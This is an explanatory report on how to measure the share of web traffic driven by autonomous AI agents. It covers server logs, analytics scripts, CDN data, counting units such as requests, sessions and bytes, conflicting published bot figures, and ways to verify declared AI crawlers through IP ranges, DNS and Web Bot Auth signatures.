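# How to measure the share of web activity driven by autonomous AI agents

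## Bots, crawlers and agents, and how websites record them

Autonomous AI agents are AI systems that choose for themselves which links to follow, which forms to fill in and which buttons to press on websites. Their share of web activity is the proportion of all activity on websites that they carry out. These agents are recent, but search engines have used programs to copy web pages since the 1990s, and price scrapers, uptime monitors and password-guessing tools came later. More recently, AI companies added programs that collect text for training and programs that look up pages to answer a user's question. Published figures usually cover all automated programs or some subset of them, and seldom the agents alone.

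Published figures differ widely. Cloudflare, whose network relays requests to a large part of the world's websites, classed 57.5% of requests for web pages as automated in early June 2026 (Tyson, 2026, *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*). The technology company 51Degrees put AI bots at 13% of web sessions (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) puts agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. These figures can all be right, because the first covers automation of every kind, the second covers the bots of AI companies, and the third covers agents as a fraction of AI traffic only. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic and that no provider has access to activity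 across the whole web (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*).

### One page load

Suppose a person opens the page for a pair of running shoes in an online shop. The browser sends the shop's server a request, a short text that names the page and includes some lines about the client, called headers. One header, the user-agent string, gives the client's name, but anyone can falsify it. The server returns the page's main document, an HTML file containing the text and a list of further files. The browser then requests those files, such as style sheets, photographs, scripts and perhaps data on current stock. A single page load can easily take dozens of requests, only one of which is an HTML request.

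For every request the server writes a line in its log. With an invented address and path, the line for the HTML document might look like this:

`203.0.113.7 [05/Dec/2026:10:14:02] "GET /shoes/trail-runner" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) Chrome"`

From left to right, the log entry gives the client's network address, the time, the requested page, a status code (200 means success), the size in bytes, the page the visitor came from (here none) and the user-agent string. None of these fields shows whether a person was present. To identify the client, the server has only the address, which a whole household or office may share, and the user-agent string, which is the client's description of itself.

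The further files usually include an analytics script. The browser runs it, and the script reports events such as page views, clicks, scrolling, searches and sign-ups to an analytics service. A visit leaves a log line whatever the client was, but it leaves an analytics record only if the client ran the script. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

### The same page, visited by software

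A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, requests a page's HTML document and moves on to the next page in its queue. It typically names itself in the user-agent string, though HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests claiming to be from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the hosting company Vercel that most AI crawlers do not run scripts. A crawler that doesn't run scripts adds a line to the shop's log for each page it requests, possibly thousands in a day, but leaves nothing in the analytics record.

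An AI fetcher requests a single page in response to a question someone has just asked an assistant. Chen and colleagues studied how these requests appear in server logs by asking the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites that the researchers ran. Each page carried a unique code, so they could match every answer to a request in the log. OpenAI's fetcher (ChatGPT-User) and Anthropic's (Claude-User) typically sent one page request per question under their own names. xAI's sent a median of six, using the user-agent strings of ordinary Mac browsers and coming from more than a thousand networks. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three fetchers ran the scripts on a page.

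Log lines also don't reliably show how many questions people asked. Chen and colleagues found that all three companies store the pages they fetch and reuse them to answer other customers' questions, OpenAI for about half an hour and the other two for a day or more. A hundred people could ask about the running shoes in one morning and the shop might log a single request. Faults can inflate the count. When the test site redirected its visitors in an endless loop, xAI's fetcher made 57 to 77 requests for one question.

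Some AI tools send requests that don't identify them as AI. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) told nine coding agents and six assistants to get the documentation at a given address, and logged their requests. Anthropic's Claude Code appeared in the log as "axios", and the agents Cline and Junie as "curl". Programmers use axios and curl as general-purpose download tools, so a site owner would classify the requests as miscellaneous automation. Most of the AI tools needed only one or two requests, whereas a human reader would have clicked through several pages.

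A browsing agent leaves quite a different record because it operates a real browser. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven of them, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet, book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. The scripts on the pages ran as they would for a person and captured typing, scrolling and mouse events. Many agents send the generic user-agent string of the browser they use, and those that run on the user's computer connect from a home network address. The shop's log then shows a full page load, including photographs, and the analytics service counts a page view. Only finer details might reveal the agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for example, describes request headers from six agents that closely resemble a browser's but contain combinations no real browser would send.

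### Where autonomy begins

The word "autonomous" mixes two properties, running without a person present and choosing what to do next. In this report, only the second makes software an agent. A browsing agent qualifies even while its user watches, because it decides each step from what the page shows. Training crawlers can run unattended for weeks, but they aren't agents because they work through a queue of addresses by rule. Search-engine crawlers, monitors and conventional scrapers are automated traffic with no AI purpose. AI-driven traffic includes browsing agents as a separate class, along with three kinds of software that are not agents: training crawlers, AI search crawlers (which build the indexes behind AI search) and AI fetchers.

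The fetcher is hard to classify. No person opens the page, and the assistant has often chosen it from many, but a person asked for the information a moment earlier, and the visit may consist of one request. AI companies disagree on whether the visit is the user's act or the assistant's. Sites list what crawlers may read in a file called robots.txt. Chen and colleagues quote OpenAI's position that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User's visits because a human initiates them. Anthropic makes no such exemption for its own fetcher.

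Companies that measure traffic also disagree about whether the fetchers are agents. In July 2026, Cloudflare introduced an "Agent" class that includes them (*Bots Changelog*, 2026). HUMAN Security classifies them as "AI scrapers", separate from its agentic class. The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement for the American advertising industry, also published definitions in July 2026, in its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026).

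| Organisation | What it calls an agent or agentic AI | Fetch for a user's question | Browser with a built-in agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | Automated activity acting in real time on a person's behalf | Agent | "Browser-use agents" count as Agent |
| HUMAN Security | AI systems that plan, decide and act autonomously to complete multi-step tasks | AI scraper | Agentic AI |
| Media Rating Council | Systems that perceive, decide and act "without human intervention" | No class of its own | "Embedded AI", listed under agentic AI |

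The measured share of agents depends heavily on whether fetchers count as agents. Over 2025 as a whole, training crawlers and scrapers together made up 99.4% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed, which leaves about 0.6% for agents. ChatGPT-User alone accounted for 31.8% of the total. Counting that one fetcher as an agent, as Cloudflare's definition would, raises the agents' share to about 32%. It seems wiser to keep fetchers separate, because readers who prefer the broad definition can add the two classes together but can't split a merged figure.

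Some sources use "agent" more loosely. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare article from July 2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold, citing the fact that more than half of traffic is non-human. That figure includes every search crawler and uptime monitor. Cloudflare's technical documentation, *Verified bots* (2026), is more careful. It lists "Transact", meaning checkout and other transactions for users, as a behaviour separate from "Agent", and allows one bot to have several behaviours. It also labels each bot "direct" if only its operator can send it out, or "intermediary" if a wide range of end users can. These labels help show who is responsible for a visit, which may matter more to a site owner than autonomy, but they do not distinguish a fetcher from a browsing agent.

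Even with a clear definition, some cases cannot be settled from a log. In Borysenko's trials, Cline made four requests where most tools made one, because it looked for files describing the site's programming interface. The model may have decided to look for them, or the developers may have written the search in as a fixed routine, but the requests would be identical either way.

Agentic browsers are also hard to measure because the person and the agent share one window. Someone might spend 20 minutes on a travel site and view 40 pages, but let the built-in agent compare hotels for two of those minutes, during which it opens 12 of the 40. The agent accounts for 10% of the time, 30% of the page views, and either one session or none, depending on the counting rule. The network address, the cookies and probably the user-agent string stay the same throughout, so the server has no obvious sign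 of the handover. HUMAN Security defines an agentic browser by the product, as one that wraps AI capabilities around a full browsing session, but a count based on the product alone would include the 18 minutes of human browsing. The Media Rating Council's wording is ambiguous. It lists assistants that "augment human capabilities" under a heading for systems that act without human intervention, and it names "human-involved" agentic exposure as a grey area that its coming standards have yet to resolve. The sound rule would be to count only the pages that open while the agent has control, but few outside the browser's maker can apply it.

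### Observation points

The traffic an observer can count depends on where they record it. A content delivery network (CDN) is a company whose servers sit between visitors and a website, store copies of its files and forward any requests they can't answer themselves. One CDN is Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss and colleagues. A CDN records every request to its customers' sites, including those it answers from a stored copy, and can compare one client's behaviour across many sites. Cloudflare's *Glossary* describes a score from 1 to 99 for each request, where 1 to 29 means likely automated and 30 to 99 means likely human. A browsing agent can score 30 or more if its browser looks ordinary enough.

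CDN records also have gaps. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) used four weeks of these records from one site, which hosts summaries of YouTube videos, to study assistants' fetches and the people assistants refer to the site. They counted a fetch only if the request named a known fetcher and Cloudflare had verified it. They counted a human visit only if the page reached an apparent end user who came from ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. These definitions are sensible but tend to undercount, because no request under the name Perplexity-User passed verification and people stopped by the site's bot challenge do not appear as visits. Cloudflare also keeps such data for only about a week, so any day not collected in time is lost.

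The site's own server log records full details of the requests that reach it, but omits those that a CDN answers on its behalf. The log can therefore show a higher automated share than the CDN's record for the same site and day. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, that AI crawlers disproportionately request rarely read pages, which its regional caches do not hold, so these requests go to the central servers. People mostly read popular pages, and caches answer many of those requests.

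A script on the page has the opposite bias. It records people and browsing agents in considerable detail but misses nearly all crawlers and fetchers. According to Borysenko, when a coding agent takes a page in one request, the script records no page view, clicks, scrolling, searches, log-ins or finished tutorials. Site owners may also filter out some of the automated visits that the script would otherwise record. Cloudflare's *What is bot traffic?* mentions a Google Analytics option to exclude known bots.

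Companies that sell bot defence combine network signals with behaviour across their customers' sites, which helps them detect agents that do not declare themselves. However, their data cover only those sites. HUMAN Security analysed more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025 but states that they do not represent all internet traffic. Over 95% of the AI-driven interactions were on retail, media and travel sites. These businesses have the most to fear from bots, so they are probably over-represented among bot-defence companies' customers.

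An advertising verifier, which checks for advertisers whether their ads reached people, records even less of a website's traffic. It measures activity only where an ad loads, and it aims to remove invalid traffic (activity that advertisers should not pay for) from the count. It also misses requests that are blocked before they reach the page. For websites that join its network after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks training and agent bots on pages that display ads. Cloudflare still records these blocked requests, but the verifier has no record of them.

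The choice of website matters as much as the instrument. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded unsolicited visits to its test sites between January and May 2026. The visitors included scrapers, search crawlers, AI crawlers and security scanners, but none clearly matched the browsing agents the paper had studied. This is little evidence that agents are absent from the web, because agents go where their users have something to do, and users have little reason to send one to a test site. In HUMAN Security's data, 77% of agent activity took place on product and search pages.

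Some activity is not recorded at any of these points. An AI system that answers from a stored copy of a page sends the website no request. An agent that completes a task through a company's programming interface does not request the company's web pages, and Osmonbekov names Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among the firms that have launched command-line tools for agents.

### The share as a fraction

Every published percentage has the same form:

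share = (units that belong to the chosen class) ÷ (units that belong to the chosen total)

The numerator and denominator of a share must count the same unit, such as requests, page views or sessions, and must come from the same observation point and period. The denominator may be all traffic, only automated traffic or only AI-driven traffic.

A hypothetical day at the shoe shop shows how much these choices change the measured share of agent traffic. Suppose the shop has no CDN and its log holds 2,000 HTML requests: 1,000 from people, 400 from search crawlers and other conventional bots, 350 from training crawlers, 200 from AI fetchers and 50 from browsing agents. Automated traffic is then 50% of the total, AI-driven traffic 30% and agent traffic 2.5%. Agents make up 8.3% of AI-driven traffic (50 of 600 requests). An analytics script that runs only for people and browsing agents would record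 1,050 page views, 4.8% of them from agents, which is almost twice their share in the log.

Cloudflare's 57.5% is the share of requests on its network that came from automated clients, AI or otherwise. The chart counts only requests that return HTML, according to Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026). The 51Degrees figure counts sessions over the twelve months to May 2026. It includes AI companies' bots but excludes Google's search crawler, which gathers pages for both ordinary search and AI. HUMAN Security's 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic, not of all web traffic.

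In principle, multiplying agents' share of AI-driven traffic by AI-driven traffic's share of all traffic gives agents' share of all traffic. On the invented day, 8.3% of 30% is 2.5%. Multiplying the published figures of 1.7% and 13% gives about 0.2%, a number with no definite meaning because the two percentages come from different websites, cover different periods and count different units, and the AI-driven traffic in one is not the same as the AI bot traffic in the other.

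## Choosing what to count: requests, pages, sessions or bytes

An analyst can measure a day's traffic in requests, pages, sessions, visitors, bytes, computing cost or finished tasks. People, crawlers and browsing agents produce these in very different proportions, so the agents' measured share of the same traffic can vary severalfold depending on the unit.

### One invented day

Suppose a small hotel-booking site receives four kinds of visitor in a day. People make 1,000 visits and open three pages on each, and every page takes 40 requests to load in full. Training crawlers request a total of 6,000 HTML documents, and nothing else, over 20 sessions. AI fetchers make 1,000 visits of one HTML request each. Browsing agents make 50 visits, open ten pages on each and load every page in full. No search crawlers or other conventional bots visit the site, so all its automated traffic is AI-driven.

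| | All requests | HTML requests | Sessions | Script-counted page views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 120,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Training crawlers | 6,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 0 |
| AI fetchers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Browsing agents | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 147,000 | 10,500 | 2,070 | 3,500 |
| Browsing agents' share | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Share of all automation | 18.4% | 71.4% | 51.7% | 14.3% |

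In the last two rows, counting all requests instead of only HTML requests cuts automation's share to about a quarter of what it was but nearly triples the share of browsing agents. A drop in the bot share is therefore weak evidence about agents, even on the same site and day.

### Requests and pages

Counting all requests weights each visitor by the number of files they load. A page opened by a person or a browsing agent counts as 40 requests, while a page taken by a crawler counts as one. The result therefore depends on page design as much as on visitors. If the booking site's developers merged its scripts and images so that a page took 20 requests, automation's share would rise from 18.4% to 22.1% with the same visitors opening the same pages. Browsers also distort the count by keeping copies of logos and style sheets, so a returning customer requests fewer files than a new one.

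Counting only HTML requests removes most of this, because a page then counts once whether a person or a bot opens it. Cloudflare applies this filter by default to the bot and human shares on Radar, its public statistics site, to represent "traditional web traffic" without images, scripts, fonts and data exchanged between programs. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) uses the same unit to divide traffic among people, AI bots and other bots. The drawback is that a page that a training crawler copies in bulk counts as much as one that a customer studies for ten minutes.

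Counting HTML requests also misses some reading by both people and AI systems. Many sites send one HTML document and then fetch data for each new screen, so a person who looks at 15 screens may make a single HTML request. Some sites give AI systems a plain-text or Markdown version of a page, and Cloudflare puts those formats in categories separate from HTML. If a site started serving crawlers Markdown instead of HTML, its bot share of HTML requests would drop even if the crawlers read as much as before. Sandi Besen of IBM Research notes in IBM's *The web's top user?* that many documentation sites now offer a text file written for language models.

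She also observes that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. A person might have opened three pages instead. Automated HTML requests would then grow sharply even if people asked the same number of questions. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah suspects that Google's AMP also lowers the human count, because it serves readers its own stored copies of web pages and those readers never reach the original site.

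Script-counted page views leave out nearly all crawlers and fetchers, so browsing agents reach their highest share, 14.3%, in the last column of the table. That makes the unit attractive for anyone interested only in agents. But the script does not separate agents from people, so the booking site's analytics service would report all 3,500 page views as human unless someone could identify the 500 from agents. People who block analytics scripts also distort the share. If they accounted for 600 of the 3,000 human page views, agents would make up 17.2% of the recorded total.

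### Sessions and unique clients

Server logs contain only requests, so an analyst has to construct sessions from them. The usual method groups log lines with the same network address and user-agent string, and treats each group as one visitor. It then goes through each group in time order and starts a new session whenever the gap between consecutive requests exceeds a limit, commonly 30 minutes. A visitor with requests at 10:14, 10:20, 10:31 and 11:15 would have two sessions, because 44 minutes passed before the last request.

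This rule works fairly well for people, who mostly use one device at a time and leave when they finish. Neither assumption holds for software. A training crawler that never pauses for half an hour has one endless session per address, so the 20 crawler sessions on the booking site represent 20 addresses in use all day. If the operator had spread the same 6,000 requests over 200 addresses, the log would show 200 sessions.

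Fetchers can be split in the same way. xAI's fetcher, described earlier, typically made six requests per question and used more than a thousand networks. If every fetcher on the booking site made six requests per question, each from a different address, 1,000 questions would count as 6,000 sessions. Automation's share of sessions would then rise from 51.7% to 85.9%, and browsing agents' share would fall from 2.4% to 0.7%.

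Session counts can be too low or too high for browsing agents. Agents that run in a company's data centre may share a few addresses and use identical browsers, so the method merges the visits of unrelated customers. If the 50 agent visits came through five such addresses and overlapped in time, they would appear as five sessions, about 0.2% of the total. The method also counts the work of an agent on the user's own computer as part of a human session, as with the agentic browsers described earlier. But if an agent finds a room and then waits 40 minutes for its user to approve the payment, the method counts two sessions for one booking.

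Cookies, small identifiers that a site asks the browser to store and send back, solve part of the problem by separating two people behind one office address, or two cloud agents with separate browser profiles. They work badly for any client that discards them, because each of its requests then looks like a first visit. On the booking site, a crawler without cookies could raise the count from 20 sessions to 6,000. A session figure, including the 13% from 51Degrees mentioned earlier, therefore means little unless its publisher states the rule used to count sessions.

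Unique clients, or "unique visitors", are the same groups without the time limit. A crawler that makes thousands of requests from one address counts once. However, *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, by Wildani and Ahmad, explains that AI crawlers can launch many independent instances that share no session. Each instance may look like a new visitor to Cloudflare's network, even when they all request the same page. An agent that starts a fresh browser for every task also counts as a new visitor each time. Counting operators would avoid this, but it requires knowing who they are, and *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, points out that it is hard to tell one robot user from another.

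### Bytes and server cost

Counting bytes gives most weight to images, video and large downloads. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia's servers could manage. But a smaller number of readers also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the video doubled the normal rate of network traffic and filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour. A count of page views would have missed this load from human readers, just as it misses the load from a program that downloads images in bulk.

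Wikimedia had less room for such a surge because its multimedia bandwidth had grown by 50% since January 2024. Mueller and colleagues attribute the growth largely to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models. If scrapers caused the whole rise, they would account for a third of present multimedia bandwidth (50 parts in 150), not half, plus whatever they were already using before 2024. Slides by Petrillo and Müller give the same figure but omit the word "multimedia", so it appears to cover all bandwidth.

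On the booking site, automation's share of bytes can vary widely depending on what the crawlers download. If an HTML document takes 100 kilobytes and a full page with photographs takes 2 megabytes, people download 6,000 megabytes, agents 1,000, crawlers 600 and fetchers 100. Automation's share is then 22.1% and the agents' share 13.0%. If the crawlers collected the photographs too, they would download 12,000 megabytes, automation's share would rise to 68.6% and the agents' share would fall to 5.2%. A single program that repeatedly downloads large files can have a similar effect. Wildani and Ahmad cite reports from Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, that AI crawlers downloaded large files hundreds of times a day.

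Server load differs from bytes because some pages take much more work to deliver than others of the same size. At Wikimedia, these are the rarely read articles that its regional caches do not hold. One of its two main data centres has to look up each such page and send it back, and crawlers cause a disproportionate number of these requests.

During a systems migration, Wikimedia's engineers noticed that only a fraction of the traffic reaching their main data centres came from clients that ran JavaScript as a browser would. They then found that bots generated at least 65% of this resource-intensive traffic to the data centres, but only about 35% of page views. The ratio of bot to human activity was therefore 65/35, or 1.86, for resource-intensive traffic and 35/65, or 0.54, for page views. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that bots generated roughly 3.4 times as much resource-intensive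 traffic per page view as people did.

The page-view figure is consistent with other data. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion Wikipedia views by non-human clients in 2025, or about 240 million a day. Human views averaged 508 million a day over ten years, which puts bots at around a third of the total. The factor of 3.4 is less certain. Petrillo and Müller describe the 65% as bots "using all available access points", which may include data interfaces that produce no page views. "Expensive" also means that a request reached a main data centre, so the 65% is a share of those requests, not of Wikimedia's spending. If running JavaScript was the main sign of a human reader, any browsing agents would have been counted as human.

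A crawler can also create extra work that gets attributed to another visitor. A cache has limited space, and Cloudflare's discards whatever has gone longest without a request. When a crawler scans thousands of obscure pages, their copies can push out popular ones, so the next person to open a popular page makes a request that takes more work to answer. Wildani and Ahmad compared one Cloudflare server with and without its identified AI crawler traffic and found that the crawlers clearly reduced the proportion of requests answered from the cache, though they describe the effect as relatively limited so far.

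A site's own choices also affect the cost. In the comments on a reprint of the Wikimedia article, the Wikipedia editor HaeB noted that there had been no public bulk download of Commons media for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the collection had to request the files one at a time. Mueller replied that scrapers also took material that Wikimedia does offer for bulk download. Both can be true, and the same demand for images would still cost a site that offers a bulk copy a different amount from one that doesn't.

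On the booking site, shares of server work can differ widely from shares measured in the other units. Suppose the site's cache answers 90% of page requests from people and agents, half of those from fetchers and 20% of those from crawlers. The server must then build 300 pages for people, 50 for agents, 500 for fetchers and 4,800 for crawlers. Automation accounts for 94.7% of that work, and agents alone for 0.9%. But agents may well spend their time searching for rooms on particular dates, and a cache can rarely answer those searches. If the server had to build all 500 of the agents' pages, their share would be 8.2%.

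### Completed tasks

All the units so far measure activity, and software can generate a lot of activity that achieves little. The alternative is to count outcomes such as bookings, purchases, submitted forms and posts. If 30 of the 1,000 human visits and 10 of the 50 agent visits ended in a booking, agents made 25% of the bookings but accounted for 2.4% of sessions. Counting bookings also excludes crawlers, because they never book anything.

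Completed tasks are probably the closest of the units to what people mean when they ask how much of the web agents are taking over, but they are also the hardest to compare across sites. A purchase, a forum post and a cancelled subscription have no common scale, and on a news site most visits have no outcome to record beyond the reading. A site's order database records that someone booked a room but not whether a person or an agent filled in the form. A person may also let an agent compare 20 hotels and then book one by hand, or choose the hotel and leave only the payment form to the agent. A count of completed tasks needs a rule for such shared work, and reasonable analysts could choose different ones.

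### Requests made and requests answered

A request in a log is an attempt, and it may not have returned a page. The first digit of the status code gives the result: 2 for success, 3 for a redirect to another address, 4 for a request the server would not or could not fulfil, and 5 for a server fault.

The distinction has become large for crawlers, though it hardly matters for people, since most of their requests succeed. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), by TechnologyChecker, a company that surveys the technologies websites use, took figures from Radar's public data interface for the week of 15 to 22 June 2026. Only 46.8% of crawler requests succeeded, compared with 80.5% in the second quarter of 2025. The share that received an error code beginning with 4 rose from 10.2% to 36.9% over the same period. In the June 2026 week, another 14.0% of requests led to redirects and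 2.3% to server errors.

TechnologyChecker labels the 4 codes "blocked", but not all of them are refusals. Codes 403 (forbidden) and 429 (too many requests) are, but 404 means that the page does not exist. Wildani and Ahmad report that a substantial fraction of requests from popular AI crawlers end in 404 errors or redirects, often because the crawler handles addresses badly. The true refusal rate is therefore below 36.9%, by an unknown amount. The rise from 10.2% to over a third in a year is harder to explain by crawler errors alone, and more blocking seems likely to account for much of it.

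At the June success rate, 2,808 of the 6,000 requests from the booking site's training crawlers would have succeeded. If all other requests succeeded, automation made 71.4% of attempted HTML requests but 58.9% of successful ones. The agents' share rises from 4.8% of attempts to 6.8% of successes because the crawlers' failed requests drop out of the total.

Attempts measure how much software tries to get from a site, and successful requests measure how much it obtains. The choice between them also affects comparisons over time. A crawler that obtained as many pages in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier would have needed about 64% more requests, because the success rate had fallen from 80.5% to 49.2%. Blocking can also increase the number of attempts, because refused crawlers may try again. In the redirect loop described earlier, xAI's fetcher made dozens of requests for one question,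 and a count of successful requests would have recorded none of them.

### Cloudflare's two figures for June 2026

In early June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic online, possibly not for the first time. The bot share on Radar hardly changed over the next few days. Tyson reported 57.5% on 4 June, and Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) gave 57.2% on 8 June. Yet TechnologyChecker, also using Radar, put bots at 35.2% for the week of 15 to 22 June and 34.8% for the month, and concluded that humans were still the majority.

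Both figures come from Cloudflare's network, but they differ because they count different units. The 57.5% comes from an HTML-only panel on Cloudflare's Radar page *Traffic Worldwide*, which also has a panel for bots as a share of HTTP requests. TechnologyChecker's query covered requests of every type.

The lower figure is a third party's compilation, but it agrees with what Cloudflare staff have published. In April 2026 Wildani and Ahmad wrote that automated traffic made up 32% of traffic across the network, and TechnologyChecker lists 31.96% for that month. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) gives first-quarter figures in both units, with 30.5% of all web traffic and more than 50% of HTML page requests. That report carries a Cloudflare author's name but is not on the company's own site, so it deserves less weight, although its 30.5% matches TechnologyChecker's value for the same quarter.

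The two shares together also reveal something about how bots behave. For HTML requests, the odds of bot to human are 57.5/42.5, or 1.35. For all requests, taking 35%, they are 35/65, or 0.54. Dividing the second by the first gives

(all bot requests ÷ all human requests) ÷ (bot HTML requests ÷ human HTML requests) = 0.54 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.4

Rearranging the left side gives the bots' total requests per HTML request, divided by the same ratio for people. So for every HTML request, bots made about 0.4 times as many requests in total as people did. If a person's browser made 40 requests for each HTML document, bots averaged 16. The result rounds to 0.40 whether one uses the June figures of 57.2% and 34.8% or those of 57.6% and 35.2%.

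It assumes that both shares cover the same websites and about the same period, although one dates from early June and the other from the middle of the month. The shares meet the first condition reasonably well, since Cloudflare's *HTTP requests* describes Radar's data as complete requests from end users to sites on its delivery network. It also assumes that both shares separate bots from people by the same score, with similar error rates for HTML and for other files. If Cloudflare mistakes an agent for a person, the agent's requests count as human in both shares.

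Refused requests are a greater worry. Cloudflare limits its chart of API traffic to successful requests, but doesn't state the same condition for bots and humans. A site that blocks a bot usually returns a short HTML error page. The bot never requests the real page's images and scripts, so blocking lowers the bots' ratio of total to HTML requests. Part of the 0.4 may therefore reflect blocking rather than how bots read pages.

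Even so, 0.4 is surprisingly high. On the invented booking site, automated visitors made 27,000 requests in all and loaded 7,500 HTML documents. That is 3.6 requests per HTML document, against 40 for people, a ratio of 0.09. Real bots evidently request much more non-HTML content than the invented ones do. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests on Cloudflare's network were for HTML. Bots would then make 5.75 of those 10 requests and 29.25 of the other 90, or about a third of the non-HTML requests.

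Several kinds of software could produce that result. If people make 40 requests per page, an average of 16 would arise when 38% of the bots' pages loaded in full and the rest were bare documents. The same average would arise if no bot loaded full pages and other programs requested only images or data, such as prices and room availability. Browsing agents load full pages, but so do conventional scrapers that run a real browser, and comparing the two shares does not distinguish between them.

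News coverage often dropped the unit and sometimes also changed the class of traffic. Wheatley (2026), in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, reported that "agentic bots" made up 57.4% of all web traffic, but the figure covered only HTML requests and included every kind of automation. TechnologyChecker made the opposite mistake when it called "bots outnumber humans" a misreading and attributed the higher estimates to security companies with a broader definition of bots. Radar's default chart showed a majority of bots that same month.

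## Identifying AI traffic that declares itself

AI traffic is easiest to count when it identifies itself. Most large AI companies give each crawler and fetcher its own user-agent string, and many publish the network addresses these programs use. Sorting a log by user-agent string is quick, but verifying that the strings are genuine takes longer and can change the totals a great deal.

### Names, addresses and host names

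The analyst starts by searching the user-agent string of every log line for known names. The content delivery network Akamai lists many of these names by purpose, including OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot under search and ChatGPT-Agent under agents. The analyst has to search for full names, because "Claude" alone would match Anthropic's training crawler, its search crawler and its fetcher. The list of names also goes out of date quickly, and an old list misses new crawlers. According to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), the crawler ShapBot was not on Cloudflare Radar's list in January 2026 but made 6.5% of AI-bot requests by November.

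A match shows only that the client sent the name, so the next step is to look up the client's address in the operator's published ranges. OpenAI's file for ChatGPT-User, for example, includes the range 40.84.221.208/28. The "/28" means that the first 28 of the address's 32 bits are fixed, so the range covers the 16 addresses from 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.223. A request that names ChatGPT-User passes if it comes from 40.84.221.210 but fails if it comes from 40.84.221.100, unless another range in the file covers that address.

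This check can reject real requests and accept false ones. Real requests fail if an operator starts using new addresses before it updates the file. In *Search Engine Journal*'s "81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake", Duane Forrester checked two weeks of logs from his own new website, and 24 of the 36 requests claiming to come from Perplexity's crawler failed. Forrester notes that Perplexity has a record of fetching from unlisted addresses, so some of the 24 may have been real. A false request can pass if the operator gives up an address it rented from a cloud company but leaves it in the file, because the next tenant can then pass as the operator. Anthropic also publishes a single file for all its bots, so an address can confirm that Anthropic sent a request, but identifying which bot sent it still depends on the declared name.

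Some operators rely on the domain name system (DNS), which links host names to addresses. Suppose a request from 203.0.113.7 identifies its sender as CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl. The server looks up the host name for that address (a reverse lookup), which should end in commoncrawl.org. It then looks up the address for that host name (a forward lookup), which should be 203.0.113.7. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can give it any reverse name, but only Common Crawl can decide which addresses the names under its domain point to.

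Reverse DNS lookups often return no name. Forrester's log had 20 requests in CCBot's name, none from Common Crawl's published addresses. Four had reverse names belonging to someone else, and the other 16 had no reverse name. He therefore classified requests as verified, spoofed or unverifiable. To resolve the 16 unverifiable requests, he searched Common Crawl's public index, which had no copy of his site in its three latest monthly crawls, and traced the addresses to cheap rented hosting in several countries. He concluded that all 20 were impostors. Few analysts could do this by hand for a large site, so large counts usually need an unverifiable category.

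### Web Bot Auth

A cryptographic signature avoids the dependence on addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol known as Web Bot Auth. It uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key, which produces signatures, and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. A signed visit works as follows:

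1. The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a file that normally sits at a fixed location on the operator's website.
2. Before each request, the agent's software assembles a short text containing at least the name of the site it is about to contact, the address of the key directory, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key.
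3. The request carries three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the directory's address, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, and Signature contains the signature itself.
4. The server fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and selects the key. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the server can log the directory's address as the client's identity.

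The signature covers the site's name, so a signature made for one site won't work on another. The minimum version covers no other part of the request, so anyone who obtains a copy of the signature can attach it to other requests to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend a limit of 24 hours and suggest that signers also cover the page's path. A stolen key is a bigger problem because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The operator can only remove the key from the directory and wait for each server's stored copy to expire.

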